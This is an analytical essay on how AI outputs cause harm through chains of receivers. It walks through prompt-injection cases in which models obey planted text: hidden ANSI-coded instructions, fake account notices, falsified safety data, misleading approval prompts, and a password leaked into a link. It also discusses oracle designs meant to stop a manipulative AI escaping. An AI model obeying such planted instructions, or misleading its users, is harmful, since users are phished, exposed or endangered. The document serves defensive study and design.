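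Some claims cannot be checked against a source. The false tip described a stranger's supposed memory of something seen on a street, which no database records. A careful checker could have noticed that the tip mentioned a description the page did not contain, but a slightly vaguer tip would have passed. Source checking is also the wrong control for harm that comes from readers acting on the output, because poison instructions are more dangerous when they agree with a chemistry textbook.

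### Labels and warnings

Labels may describe where an item came from or warn that it could be wrong, but they leave readers to decide what to do with it.

OpenAI marks the origin of its images with an invisible watermark called SynthID, which can survive a screenshot, and with signed data attached to the file under the C2PA standard, which can hold more detail. It is also previewing a website where people can check an image for either mark. ChatGPT now responds to requests to depict election interference with cartoon-like pictures, so that viewers are less likely to mistake an invented scene for a photograph, even without checking its origin.

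Marks of origin do not show whether a picture is misleading. An AI-generated diagram of a polling station can be accurate, and a real photograph can have a false caption. A missing mark proves little, since the image may come from another company's model. OpenAI acknowledges that these tools "aren't a complete solution to election-related deception". Image marks also do not help with plain sentences typed into a form, which is all the Philadelphia site received.

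General warnings have a different weakness, which is that they don't show the reader which answers are wrong. If a chatbot gets one voting answer in seven wrong and prints the same caution under all of them, a reader who takes the caution seriously has to check every answer, and a reader who has seen it many times may stop noticing it. A warning that appears only when the system finds a conflict between sources would be more informative, but it depends on the system checking the sources correctly. OpenAI gives no figures on how often people notice its labels or change their minds because of them.

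For someone who wants dangerous instructions, a warning is no obstacle. It may even confirm that the instructions are real.

### Expert review

A qualified person can use context that software lacks. An election official knows about last month's court ruling, and a toxicologist can tell whether an answer gives practical help or only repeats what is in any textbook. Experts can therefore address both harm to the reader and harm done through the reader, if the company finds the right expert for each subject.

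Reviewers do not always agree. In the 2024 election tests, the raters were specialists, but the researchers still relied on a majority vote to decide whether an answer was accurate. Reviewing the 10,940 flags in the base-rate example would also take about 365 hours at two minutes each, with most of that time spent on harmless text. A reviewer who has just dismissed ten false alarms may well dismiss the next flag too quickly.

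A person cannot approve every sentence in a live conversation without making the chatbot useless. Review before release suits outputs that are few and in which mistakes would be serious, such as a published voting guide or a message to the police. For the rest, experts can examine a sample afterwards and use the mistakes they find to improve the classifier.

The 50 outputs that the classifier missed are among the 989,060 it did not flag, so sampling the flagged outputs will not find them. They make up about one in 20,000 of the unflagged outputs, and an expert who read 1,000 of those at random would have about a 5% chance of finding at least one. The company would therefore struggle to confirm from its own traffic that the classifier catches 95%, and would have to estimate the figure from hand-written test cases.

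## Attacks that pass from one level to the other

An output can pass through several receivers before it harms anyone, and the kind of threat can change along the way. Suppose a forged invoice leads an AI accounts assistant to put a script into its summary. The browser runs the script, which displays a fake prompt to log in again. The clerk trusts the prompt and types a password, which goes to the attacker. A web security team would call this injection and fix the encoding, while a fraud team would call it phishing and warn the clerks, and each would be correctly describing only part of the incident.

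It is more useful to classify the steps. A *step* is one receiver acting on what it receives. When the browser runs the script, that is an exploit-level step, and when the clerk believes the box, that is a meaning-level one. If pᵢ is the probability that step i succeeds once the earlier steps have succeeded, then

P(harm) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A control that reduces any one factor to zero stops the attack. Correct encoding can do that at the browser, whereas a warning to the clerks only reduces theirs. Someone who classified the whole incident as phishing might never look for the step that can be fixed completely.

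The formula has two limits. An attacker may find a way around the repaired step, for instance by having the assistant ask for the password in ordinary words. Some attacks also do damage before the last step, so a control there comes too late. An incident register may still need a single label per entry, for example to count losses, but that label is a poor guide to repairs.

The tables here count prompt injection as exploit-level, although encoding does not stop it.

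### Terminal codes that hide text

Coding agents often run in a terminal and connect to outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP*, an April 2025 post by the security company Trail of Bits, describes how a malicious tool can use ANSI escape codes to hide text from the user that the model still reads. The company tested version 0.2.76 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that it did not filter these codes out of text supplied by tools.

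In the demonstration, a tool returns a dull description of the user's computers. Codes around one sentence turn its letters white, so on a white background the user sees a gap. The model still reads the sentence, a claim that the Windows machine must get its Python software from a particular server. When the user later asks for help, the model recommends that server, which belongs to the attacker.

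| Step | Level | Control at this step |
|---|---|---|
| The terminal obeys the colour codes and hides a sentence | Exploit | Replace the escape character before display |
| The model accepts the sentence as a fact about the user's computers | Exploit, by prompt injection | Connect only to tools that somebody has reviewed |
| The user believes the model's recommendation | Meaning | Compare the server with the company's own list |
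| The user's computer runs the attacker's software | Exploit | Block downloads from unapproved servers |

The first control fully protects the terminal but does not by itself stop the attack. It makes the sentence visible, but the user still has to read it and notice that it is odd. The model receives the same words with or without the control.

A tool can hide more with other codes, which move the cursor up to print over an earlier line or clear the screen. In one of Trail of Bits' examples, a fake report of a security scan that found no problems covers the malicious instruction, so the same text hides the attack and reassures the user. Terminals also support links whose visible address differs from their destination.

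Trail of Bits recommends replacing the escape character with a placeholder. Some developers have since done this or more. Hoxha changed the coding agent Crush to neutralise escape codes in tool output (*Merge pull request #176 from charmbracelet/escape-sequences*). Another open-source agent, *atomcode-tuix 4.23.1*, also removes a second range of control characters, which can start the same commands in a different form. Anthropic (2026) made a narrower change to Claude Code's extension for the VS Code editor on 6 November. Links in Claude's replies that point to Claude's sign-in, connector or programming addresses now appear as text showing the address, instead of opening in the browser.

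### Page content inside ChatGPT's answer

*ChatGPhish*, published on 29 May 2026 by the identity security company Permiso, describes an attack that needs no control codes. The attacker adds a paragraph to a web page, such as the description of a software project, with instructions for any assistant summarising the page to follow the summary with a notice about the user's account. When the user opens the page in Firefox and chooses to have ChatGPT summarise it, ChatGPT writes a genuine summary, then adds a notice that a new device has joined the account, with a link.

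| Step | Level | Control at this step |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT follows the page's formatting instruction | Exploit, by prompt injection | Detect instructions in the page, which will miss some |
| The chat window makes the link live and loads any image | Exploit | Show outside addresses as plain text and load no images |
| The user takes the notice for a message from OpenAI | Meaning | Mark which words came from the page |
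| The user types a password into the attacker's site | Meaning | Use a password manager that recognises only the real site |

In one variant, the notice contains a picture of a QR code. The user scans it with a phone, so the desktop browser's warnings about suspicious addresses don't apply. Loading the picture also reveals the user's network address and the time of the answer to the attacker's server. This leak happens before the user decides anything, so the user can't prevent it by being careful. Showing addresses as plain text would stop the leak completely but the phishing only partly, because a worried user might copy the address by hand.

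Permiso reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 April. OpenAI replied the next day that it could not reproduce it from the details supplied. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May, which was marked "Not Applicable" and later marked as a duplicate of an existing report. On 7 May Permiso asked for the wider effects to be considered, including the phishing. Permiso's timeline, which ends with publication, records no fix.

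The duplicate status suggests that OpenAI already knew about at least part of the problem. The timeline does not include OpenAI's reasons for the "Not Applicable" verdict, but a reviewer looking only for a technical break-in might well have reached it, since the attack does not run a script or break into any OpenAI system. Permiso gives no figures for how often ChatGPT complied and did not test whether users would believe the notice.

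### Biased summaries and falsified compliance documents

A false account notice at least looks out of place in a summary. A summary with the wrong tone does not. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-in-Content Attacks*, tested seven chat services through their ordinary websites. They uploaded Word files with one instruction in the middle of harmless text, then asked for something generic such as a summary. The instruction took one of four forms:

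- pretend that the file has a format problem and cannot be processed
- reply with an unrelated sentence
- recommend a website instead of summarising
- call the document outdated and mostly useless, however good it seems

The instruction to disparage the document worked on five of the seven services, the website recommendation on four, and the other two instructions on three each. Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi followed all four instructions, while ChatGPT 4o and Claude Sonnet 4 followed none. Perplexity followed only the instruction to disparage the document. That instruction may have worked most often because it leaves the user's task in place and changes only how the service carries it out.

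The models date from mid-2025, and the paper gives one pass or fail for each pairing. Kimi's responses varied between identical tests, so a pass does not mean that a service would always resist the attack.

In another test, the file contained a hidden instruction for Grok 3 to put any password from the conversation into the address of the site it recommended. Grok 3 did so. If the user clicks the link, the same kind of instruction causes a data leak instead of a bad opinion.

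Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, studied documents that people's safety can depend on. Their six tasks included summarising a chemical's hazards from the supplier's safety data sheet, writing work orders for machine maintenance, and preparing quality-control reports. Five models each received five invented source documents per task. The researchers either hid an instruction in the source document or added it to the end of the prompt. The instructions told the model to override its task, leave something out, falsify a value, break the required format or leak information.

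Of 3,000 attacks, 65.1% succeeded. That average depends heavily on the choice of models, because three of the five were small open models, against which attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. The success rate was 55.8% against GPT-4o and 10.7% against Claude Sonnet. (The paper identifies the Claude model as version 4.6 in one place and version 5 in others.) A dishonest supplier can usually reach only the source document. Instructions placed there succeeded 57.0% of the time, compared with 73.2% for those added to the prompt.

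Falsification was the most successful kind of attack in every task. It worked in all of GPT-4o's trials and 45% of Claude's, while no other kind worked on Claude more than 5% of the time. Watson and colleagues suggest that a request to correct a value resembles ordinary work, so the model is less likely to treat it as an attack.

Claude's 45% attack success rate may be somewhat too high, because the researchers measured success by searching the outputs for known signs of each attack. In one procurement task, Claude noted that the document had tried to change the price to $0.01 and that it had used the real total of $11,040.00. A search for the false price alone would count that warning as a successful attack. An attack can also succeed through the warning itself, as when Claude flagged a confidential reference number as suspicious and printed the number in its warning.

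| Step | Level | Control at this step |
|---|---|---|
| The model obeys the hidden instruction and changes a hazard rating | Exploit, by prompt injection | Compare the rating with the visible source document |
| A worker trusts the rating and handles the chemical unsafely | Meaning | Have a safety officer check the rating against an independent database |

The hidden instruction gives a dishonest supplier an advantage over printing the false rating in the data sheet, because an inspector who opens the sheet finds the correct rating and only the model's summary is wrong. Watson and colleagues recommend cross-checking several sources. Using a second model to read the same file would be a poor substitute, since it would process the same instruction.

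### Trojan Source and the shared cause

In each of these attacks, the person sees something different from what the software processes. The problem is older than language models. In 2021, Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge described Trojan Source, an attack on programmers. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes invisible characters that reverse the direction of text, because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left. An attacker can put these characters into a program's comments, which are notes the computer ignores, so that the screen shows the program's text in a different order from the one in the file.

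A reviewer might see a line that checks a user's password, followed by a comment. The *compiler*, which turns the programmer's text into a working program, reads the characters in their stored order, so it treats the check as part of the comment and leaves it out.

1. The editor reorders the text on the screen. This is an exploit-level step, and an editor that makes the direction characters visible would break the chain.
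2. The reviewer believes the display and approves the change, which is a meaning-level step. Testing the program with a wrong password could reveal the missing check.
3. The compiler builds a program without the check, which is an exploit-level step. A compiler that rejects the characters would stop it.

Let D(s) be what the screen shows for a text s, and A(s) what the software does with it. A person can rely on the screen only if, for any two texts s and t,

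D(s) = D(t) implies A(s) = A(t)

Texts that look the same must have the same effect. Trojan Source and white text in a terminal both break this rule. The technical fix for both is to display or reject the characters responsible. After 2021, several compilers and code-hosting sites, including GitHub, began to warn about or reject characters that control text direction. Letters that look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a", need a separate check.

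ChatGPhish breaks the rule differently, because the user can read all of the false notice but can't see where it came from. A notice from OpenAI looks the same as one from the web page, so the display has to show the source.

A summary can't satisfy the rule, however it is displayed. It leaves things out on purpose, so many different documents can have the same summary. Users can recover what is missing only by opening the document, which is the work they wanted to avoid. So while a company can fix hidden characters once for everybody, it has to decide case by case which summaries to check against the original.

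### Invented package names

Attacks can also begin with a false statement and end in a technical compromise. Programmers usually install *packages*, ready-made pieces of code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. In *slopsquatting*, the trick mentioned earlier, an attacker registers a package name that a model has invented.

| Step | Level | Control at this step |
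|---|---|---|
| The model recommends a package that does not exist | Meaning | Look the name up before showing it |
| An attacker registers the name with malicious code | Neither: no output reaches a receiver | Registries can reserve or ban the name |
| A developer believes the recommendation and installs the package | Meaning | Allow only packages on an approved list |
| The package runs the attacker's code | Exploit | Install in a sandbox that holds no passwords |

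The simplest control, checking that a package name exists, catches invented names that nobody has registered, but those would only have produced an error message. Once an attacker has registered the name, the check succeeds and the dangerous package passes. A list of approved packages does not have this weakness, because registering a name does not add it to the list. If a coding agent installs packages by itself, the list has to apply to the agent too, because no developer has a chance to doubt the name.

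Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 invent package names. The study reused programming questions from 2024, generated 199,840 answers and checked the package names against the live registries in November. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, and between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name. Every model did worse in Python than in JavaScript.

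The 2024 study that supplied the questions found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the open model in Churilov's group, had a rate of 4.8%, so the gap between open and commercial models had closed, at least among leading models. The best commercial rate had barely changed from 3.6%.

All five models produced 104 of the same nonexistent package names. This reduces the attacker's work, since one registration can reach the users of several companies. More than half of the shared names differ by a single character from a real package. Attackers can't register all of them. When Churilov sent PyPI an earlier version of the list, PyPI found that its rules on banned and similar names left 41 open to registration.

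Attackers seem to have made little use of the opportunity so far. Of 2,282 invented package names, 25 became real packages within about six months, and researchers or defenders may have registered some of those. One of the 25 contained malware. Models still recommended at least 23 names whose packages had contained malware before the registries removed it. These counts probably understate the danger from a determined attacker, who would choose the names that models repeat most often.

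Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for six months, so the study could test whether publication attracts attackers. Among comparable names, packages appeared under none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones. The groups were so small that the study could have detected only a rise from about 1% to more than 10%, so publication could still have a moderate effect.

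Invention rates also depend on how researchers check the names. Churilov's earlier figures were about a fifth too high, mainly because they counted correct code as invention when a package's internal name differed from its registered one. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), which tests coding models that run on a user's own computer, flagged 179 of 823 package names, or 21.7%. Half of the flagged names existed on PyPI but had details that looked suspicious, so about 11% of the 823 names did not exist.

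### Commands that a person pastes

A developer who copies an installation command from a chat window moves text from one receiver to another. Criminals first exploited this habit on ordinary websites, without AI. In a technique called ClickFix, which spread in 2024, a page shows a false error message or a test to prove that the visitor is human, then tells the visitor to copy a command and paste it into the computer's command window.

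An assistant could deliver the same message through either route above, for example as a "repair" at the end of a ChatGPhish summary.

1. The assistant follows an instruction in a web page and recommends the command. This is exploit-level, by prompt injection, and an injection detector may catch it.
2. The user believes that the command will fix something. This is meaning-level, and a label showing that the advice came from the web page would give the user a reason for doubt.
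3. The shell runs the pasted command. This is exploit-level, and an employer can stop it by preventing ordinary accounts from running unapproved programs.

The inert-text test gives the wrong answer for this incident if applied only once. The chat window shows the command as plain text and the harm still occurs, so the threat appears to be entirely at the meaning level. But the text stops being inert when the user moves it to the shell. Applying the test to each receiver in turn identifies the third step, where a technical control is possible.

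### What an approval prompt shows

A coding agent proposes a command and runs it when the user presses a key, which takes fewer steps than copying the command from a chat window into a shell. The approval step is meant to let the user judge the command before it runs, but that judgment depends on what the approval prompt shows.

The security company Checkmarx calls its attack on these approval prompts "Lies-in-the-Loop". The attacker plants text where the agent will read it, such as in a bug report, to make the agent ask for approval to run a dangerous command and present the request misleadingly. The attacker can pad the prompt with harmless text until the command is out of view, or have the agent describe the command as routine. Checkmarx's demonstration only opened the calculator, but the same approval could have started any program.

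| Step | Level | Control at this step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows the planted text and proposes a dangerous command | Exploit, by prompt injection | Restrict what the agent may propose after reading outside text |
| The prompt displays padding or codes that hide the command | Exploit | Refuse approval unless the whole command is visible |
| The user believes the agent's description and approves | Meaning | Have a separate check judge the command without the description |
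| The shell runs the command | Exploit | Run it in a sandbox with few powers |

Anthropic closed Checkmarx's report as "Informative", reasoning that the user could see the command and reject it. It added that it would be very interested in a way to run code without a confirmation prompt. On this view, the software's responsibility ends when the user approves the command. That is reasonable when the prompt shows the command clearly, but not when the attacker controls what the user sees. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs*, Microsoft's Copilot Chat also filtered Markdown poorly, so injected elements could mislead its users. On 30 October 2026 Anthropic added a partial remedy. The list of recently blocked actions in Claude Code no longer lets users approve a call that they cannot read in full, even if only because the terminal window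 is too short.

An earlier approval can also cover more than the user intended. Tracebit, another security company, found that Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, could silently run malicious commands while a user explored an untrusted project. Tracebit blamed a combination of prompt injection, poor checking of commands and a misleading display. TechRadar's *Google Gemini security flaw could have let anyone access systems* explains that the attack paired a harmless command from the user's list of permitted commands with a second that stole data. Tracebit reported the flaw two days after the tool's release in June 2025, and Google fixed it in version 0.1.14.

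A prompt can be complete and accurate and still give the user too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py. The command is short and familiar, but its effect depends on what the file contains. By the rule above, two requests can look identical and do different things. The study found that such uninformative prompts contributed to the damage in 31 of the reports. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

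Clearer wording in a dialog can help. Check Point Research's *rce and api token exfiltration through claude code project files* reports that Anthropic rewrote one dialog to state plainly that a project's settings might run commands. The researchers judged that this would make it much harder for an attacker to get a user's consent, so they looked for a way to avoid asking for it and turned to two settings that allowed automatic approval.

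### How well people review what they approve

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most proposed commands are safe, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. But the same post reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. People may look harder at a plan because they can judge whether it matches what they want, whereas a single command is hard to judge out of context.

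To measure mistakes directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. Partway through each coding session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. *Auto mode*, a classifier that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

Auto mode blocked 137 of the 143 commands that the testers rejected, as well as 800 that they approved. If either one could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding this kind of human review to auto mode would have raised protection by about half a percentage point.

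Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That is close to the 3% of permission prompts that users reject in general, so by then the testers may hardly have been distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones. Fatigue is the obvious explanation. Another is that people who approve quickly get through more prompts, so careless testers may have been overrepresented late in the sessions.

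The experiment probably understates how well people perform in their own work. The testers were not risking their own projects, and the study came from a company that was about to replace prompts with its classifier. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

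Independent evidence about human attention points the same way, though it is self-reported. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among other developers the figure was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Careful review of code is therefore weak evidence of careful review of commands, which matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

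Of developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how much and how long people had used agents. Awareness probably does not cause carelessness, but the result gives little reason to expect warnings to help. Developers who inspected *diffs* (line-by-line displays of what changed) were less likely to skip close review for four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and reading secrets.

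*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A product that learns from past approvals could therefore misread fatigue as trust. The study suggests that prompts should show whether the user could undo the action. Users could judge that even when they can't interpret the command.

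A misleading description can also lead a classifier to approve a dangerous command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the company tried to prevent this. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return, so a reassuring description of a dangerous command never reaches it. The drawback is that the classifier sometimes cannot determine where the agent got a value, such as the number of a job it is trying to cancel.

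In tests described in that post, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. A request to "clean up" a piece of work, for example, does not necessarily give permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic still advises people to review actions themselves when the agent is changing important live systems.

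## Which defences work against both kinds of threat

Most of the controls described so far are meant for one kind of threat. *Transfer* is the degree to which such a control also reduces the other.

Whether a control works against both kinds of threat depends on what it inspects or limits. It can't distinguish between two outputs that are the same in everything it observes. Suppose a supplier's invoice is for $500. The summaries "Total: $500" and "Total: $50" contain the same kinds of characters, come from the same assistant and go to the same clerk, so an encoder, an address allowlist and a sandbox will let both through. A control can tell them apart only by comparing what they mean with the invoice.

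| What the control acts on | Examples | Expected transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the text | Encoding, swapping characters | Very little, because a false statement needs no special characters |
| Source | Information-flow control | Some, if an outsider's text caused the harm |
| Destination and powers | Allowlists, sandboxes, least privilege, payment caps | Some, because the limit holds whatever the payload |
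| Meaning | Content classifiers, source checks | Depends on the question the control answers |

Limits on an agent's powers give some protection against both kinds of threat. If its payments are capped at $1,000 a day, the agent can lose no more than that each day, whether an attacker has hijacked it or it has misread an invoice. But the cap doesn't stop a clerk who believes a false summary from paying out of a different account.

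### Evidence for the rule

Defences that target the form of text do badly against fluent attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and attacked each one. The attack placed ordinary sentences in front of a harmful request and searched for the combinations that worked best. It succeeded 74% of the time against the unprotected model. One safeguard, which sends the model several copies of each prompt with 10% of the characters swapped and then takes a vote, reduced the success rate only to 65%. A guard model that classifies prompts and answers by their content reduced it to 3%. The other five safeguards, two of which look for odd-looking text, made no detectable difference.

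Swapping characters is suited to stopping attacks that use gibberish strings, which may fail when a single letter changes, but a fluent sentence still makes sense after a few typos. The guard model's advantage is also less secure than it looks, because 19% of attacks got past it when another model rewrote the prompts, even with a thirtieth of the search budget.

Controls based on where text comes from can stop an agent from mistaking an outsider's text for its user's instructions. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes that failure from "judgment manipulation", in which false or slanted data misleads the agent without any injected command. The agent has to read the data to make its decision, so labelling an invoice as untrusted cannot stop its figures from affecting the agent's summary. The label also does not help when the invoice is genuine and the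 model misreads it.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), by Luca Beurer-Kellner and thirteen colleagues, gives the clearest example of limiting an output's destination and powers. A user asks an agent to send the day's schedule to John Doe, and the agent fixes its plan before it reads the calendar. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can no longer change who receives the email, but it can still change what the email tells John. Fixing the plan keeps the schedule away from strangers and limits any false content to one reader, so the defence transfers partially between the two kinds of threat.

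A policy on what an agent may release has the same gap. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that developers must write such a policy for each task, and that it does not describe what an injection adds. For example, a policy that allows an email to John allows it whether the schedule in the email is right or wrong.

### Restricted answers

Developers can also limit what a model is able to express. If a program accepts only one of *k* fixed answers, each answer carries at most

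log₂ *k* bits

of information. A yes or no carries one bit, and a choice among 200 supplier numbers carries 7.6. By comparison, a sentence of 100 ordinary keyboard characters can carry up to 657 bits. A script cannot fit into a yes or no, and neither can an instruction to another model. The designer can also inspect every possible answer in advance, which is impossible with free text.

However few bits the answer contains, the harm depends on what the receiver does with the worst permitted answer. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) also uses the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV. If the employer's software let the model answer only "interview" or "reject", the hidden text could no longer make the model leak a file or write a flattering report. But it could still achieve the applicant's goal by changing "reject" to "interview".

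Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues tested the idea on three agents in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025). In each agent, one model reads the untrusted text but cannot choose actions. It can pass only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list to a second model, which acts. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, then the share of attacks that succeeded.

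| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The restriction did not hurt the first two agents' performance, since star ratings and time slots fit into fixed fields. The bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to bug reports, which explain much of the problem in ordinary language that the fields could not hold.

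The results cover only injected instructions. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading data from their definition of an attack and acknowledge that an attacker could still get the first model to pass on irrelevant information. For example, a misleading bug report might direct the agent to the wrong file.

The shopping agent has some protection against false content. The first model turns each customer review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. From the reviews, the second model receives only the median scores and the number of reviews. One dishonest review can hardly move a median, but someone who writes more than half of the reviews can set it. The second model also reads the rest of the product page directly, so the design depends on the seller being honest.

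Fields need limits on size as well as type. A whole number of unlimited length can encode any text, and so can a long list of short numbers. Jacob and colleagues cap list length for this reason. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest letting a coding agent see outside documentation only as a strict list of functions, with names of up to 30 characters. Willison (2025), in a post about that paper, doubts that this is safe, because a function's name could contain an instruction to run a destructive command. Thirty letters, digits and underscores can hold almost 180 bits, enough for a short sentence.

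Including a "cannot tell" answer also helps. In *SPA* (2026), a system for agents that work across many requests, the model that reads untrusted data has no tools and must reply in a fixed format. Its instructions are to return a failure value, where the format has one, if the data do not answer the question. Without that option, a model that cannot read an invoice has to guess between "approve" and "reject".

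Willison describes another of the paper's patterns, in which an agent finds this month's invoices and sends them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is relevant. An attacker who plants a malicious file cannot redirect the invoices to a stranger, but can get that file included. If the file is a forged invoice, the accounts department receives it from an assistant it trusts, so a meaning-level threat gets through even though the system worked as designed.

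### Earlier proposals for question-answering AIs

AI safety researchers had proposed restricted answers before language models were in wide use, but for a different reason. They worried that an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, might use its answers to manipulate people into giving it more power. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that at least one possible answer would lead to the oracle's escape. Their "low-bandwidth oracle" can choose only from a list of answers that people have judged safe. In the strictest version, it answers one question with yes or no.

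Safe answers can become dangerous in combination. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer needs 10 bits. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each, but the oracles might cooperate to send a 10-bit message that nobody had judged safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want people to check and reward each answer before asking for the next, and each oracle to maximise only its reward for the current answer.

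A short answer can also cause the outcome it predicts. If an oracle names the company whose shares will rise most, investors may buy them and push up the price, even though the oracle only picked from a harmless-looking list. The paper's second design, the "counterfactual oracle", removes the incentive for such manipulation instead of limiting the answer's length. The oracle earns a reward only on the rare occasions when nobody sees its answer and an automatic system scores it against events, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. This works only for questions that events can later settle, and only if developers can make an AI that pursues nothing but that reward.

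*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) instead proposes limiting oracles to mathematical questions, but acknowledges that even these oracles can pose risks.

Repetition weakens every limit of this kind. If each answer carries at most *C* bits, then *T* answers can carry up to *T* × *C* bits. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) notes this for attackers who extract secrets from company chatbots. Someone who can ask 1,000 yes-or-no questions can learn up to 1,000 bits, more than enough for a password.

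### Automatic rewriting

A system can have a model reword text before passing it on, which breaks anything that depends on exact characters. For a browser or database, rewording is a poor substitute for encoding, which works every time. Rewording is more useful when the receiver is another language model, for which no encoder exists, because it can break strings of gibberish and may drop stray instructions.

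Rewording does not remove harmful content. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) found this by accident in *BELLS-O*, while building a test for harm detectors. They had used a Mistral model to write harmful samples, and Mistral's own detector scored suspiciously well, apparently because it recognised the style. They therefore had other models reword the samples while keeping the intent. Rewording sometimes changed the exact meaning of the 1,000 harmful answers, but the answers stayed as harmful or became more so, because the new versions left out the originals' cautious qualifications.

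A defender could instead tell the rewriting model to remove anything false or dangerous. The rewriter would then be acting as a content classifier and would make the same mistakes. It could also introduce new errors, for example by changing a correct figure in a company's accounts.

The rewriting model also has to read the hostile text. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reproduces a prompt that instructs such a model to check a text for injected instructions and, if it finds any, return the text without them. The suspect text is in the same prompt, so an attacker can address the rewriter directly. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* includes an optional rewriter in its design and treats it as trusted, which is a strong assumption if the rewriter is a language model.

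Guard models have failed in this position. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them and found that two could be led to produce harmful content instead of blocking it. Software can reject anything a guard model returns other than the verdict it is supposed to give, but a rewriter has to return free text, which gives an attacker more options.

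In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues reviewed 272 studies collected up to May 2026 and ran their own tests of nine defences against requests for harmful content. Some defences reduced harmful answers but made models worse at ordinary tasks, and a defence could turn a safe answer into a harmful one. A rewriter therefore needs the same precautions as any model that reads untrusted text. It should have no tools, and other software should still encode its output.

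### Delay, rate limits and logging

These three controls ignore what an output contains, so they apply to both kinds of threat.

Delaying an action gives somebody time to check it. If the accounts office holds every change of bank details for 24 hours and phones the supplier before applying it, the office can catch a false change caused by a hijacked agent, a forged letter or an honest misreading. The delay is useless if nobody makes the call. It also has to come before the harmful step, so a delay on payments does not prevent a leak that happens when a browser loads an image.

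Rate limits work against attackers who need many attempts. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) gives the minimum number of queries as

N = log(1/ε) / I

where ε is the error rate the attacker will accept and I is the information that each response reveals about the attacker's target. For an error rate of 1%, log₂(1/0.01) is 6.6 bits. An attacker who learns one bit per query needs at least 7 queries, but one who learns a hundredth of a bit needs at least 665. A limit of 50 queries a day would stretch the second attack over two weeks.

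In tests on seven language models, the number of queries attacks took closely followed this inverse relationship. Showing the model's reasoning or its token probabilities leaked about half a bit more per query and cut the typical number of queries for a jailbreak from thousands to tens. Rate limits are therefore much more effective when each response reveals little.

Rate limits offer little protection against text that an attacker plants once for the system to find. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend them against people who query a model directly, but recommend source labels, allowlists, filtering of retrieved text and least privilege against planted web pages and emails. EchoLeak took a single email, and a false total can succeed with only one reader.

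Logging helps after the event. If the log records each summary, its source and its recipients, the company can find everyone who received the false total and send them a correction. A log that lists only tool calls would not show that the content had changed. A correction cannot recover leaked data or make someone forget how to produce a poison. The full log also holds sensitive text, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list abuse of logs among the insider threats.

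### Using detectors on the other kind of threat

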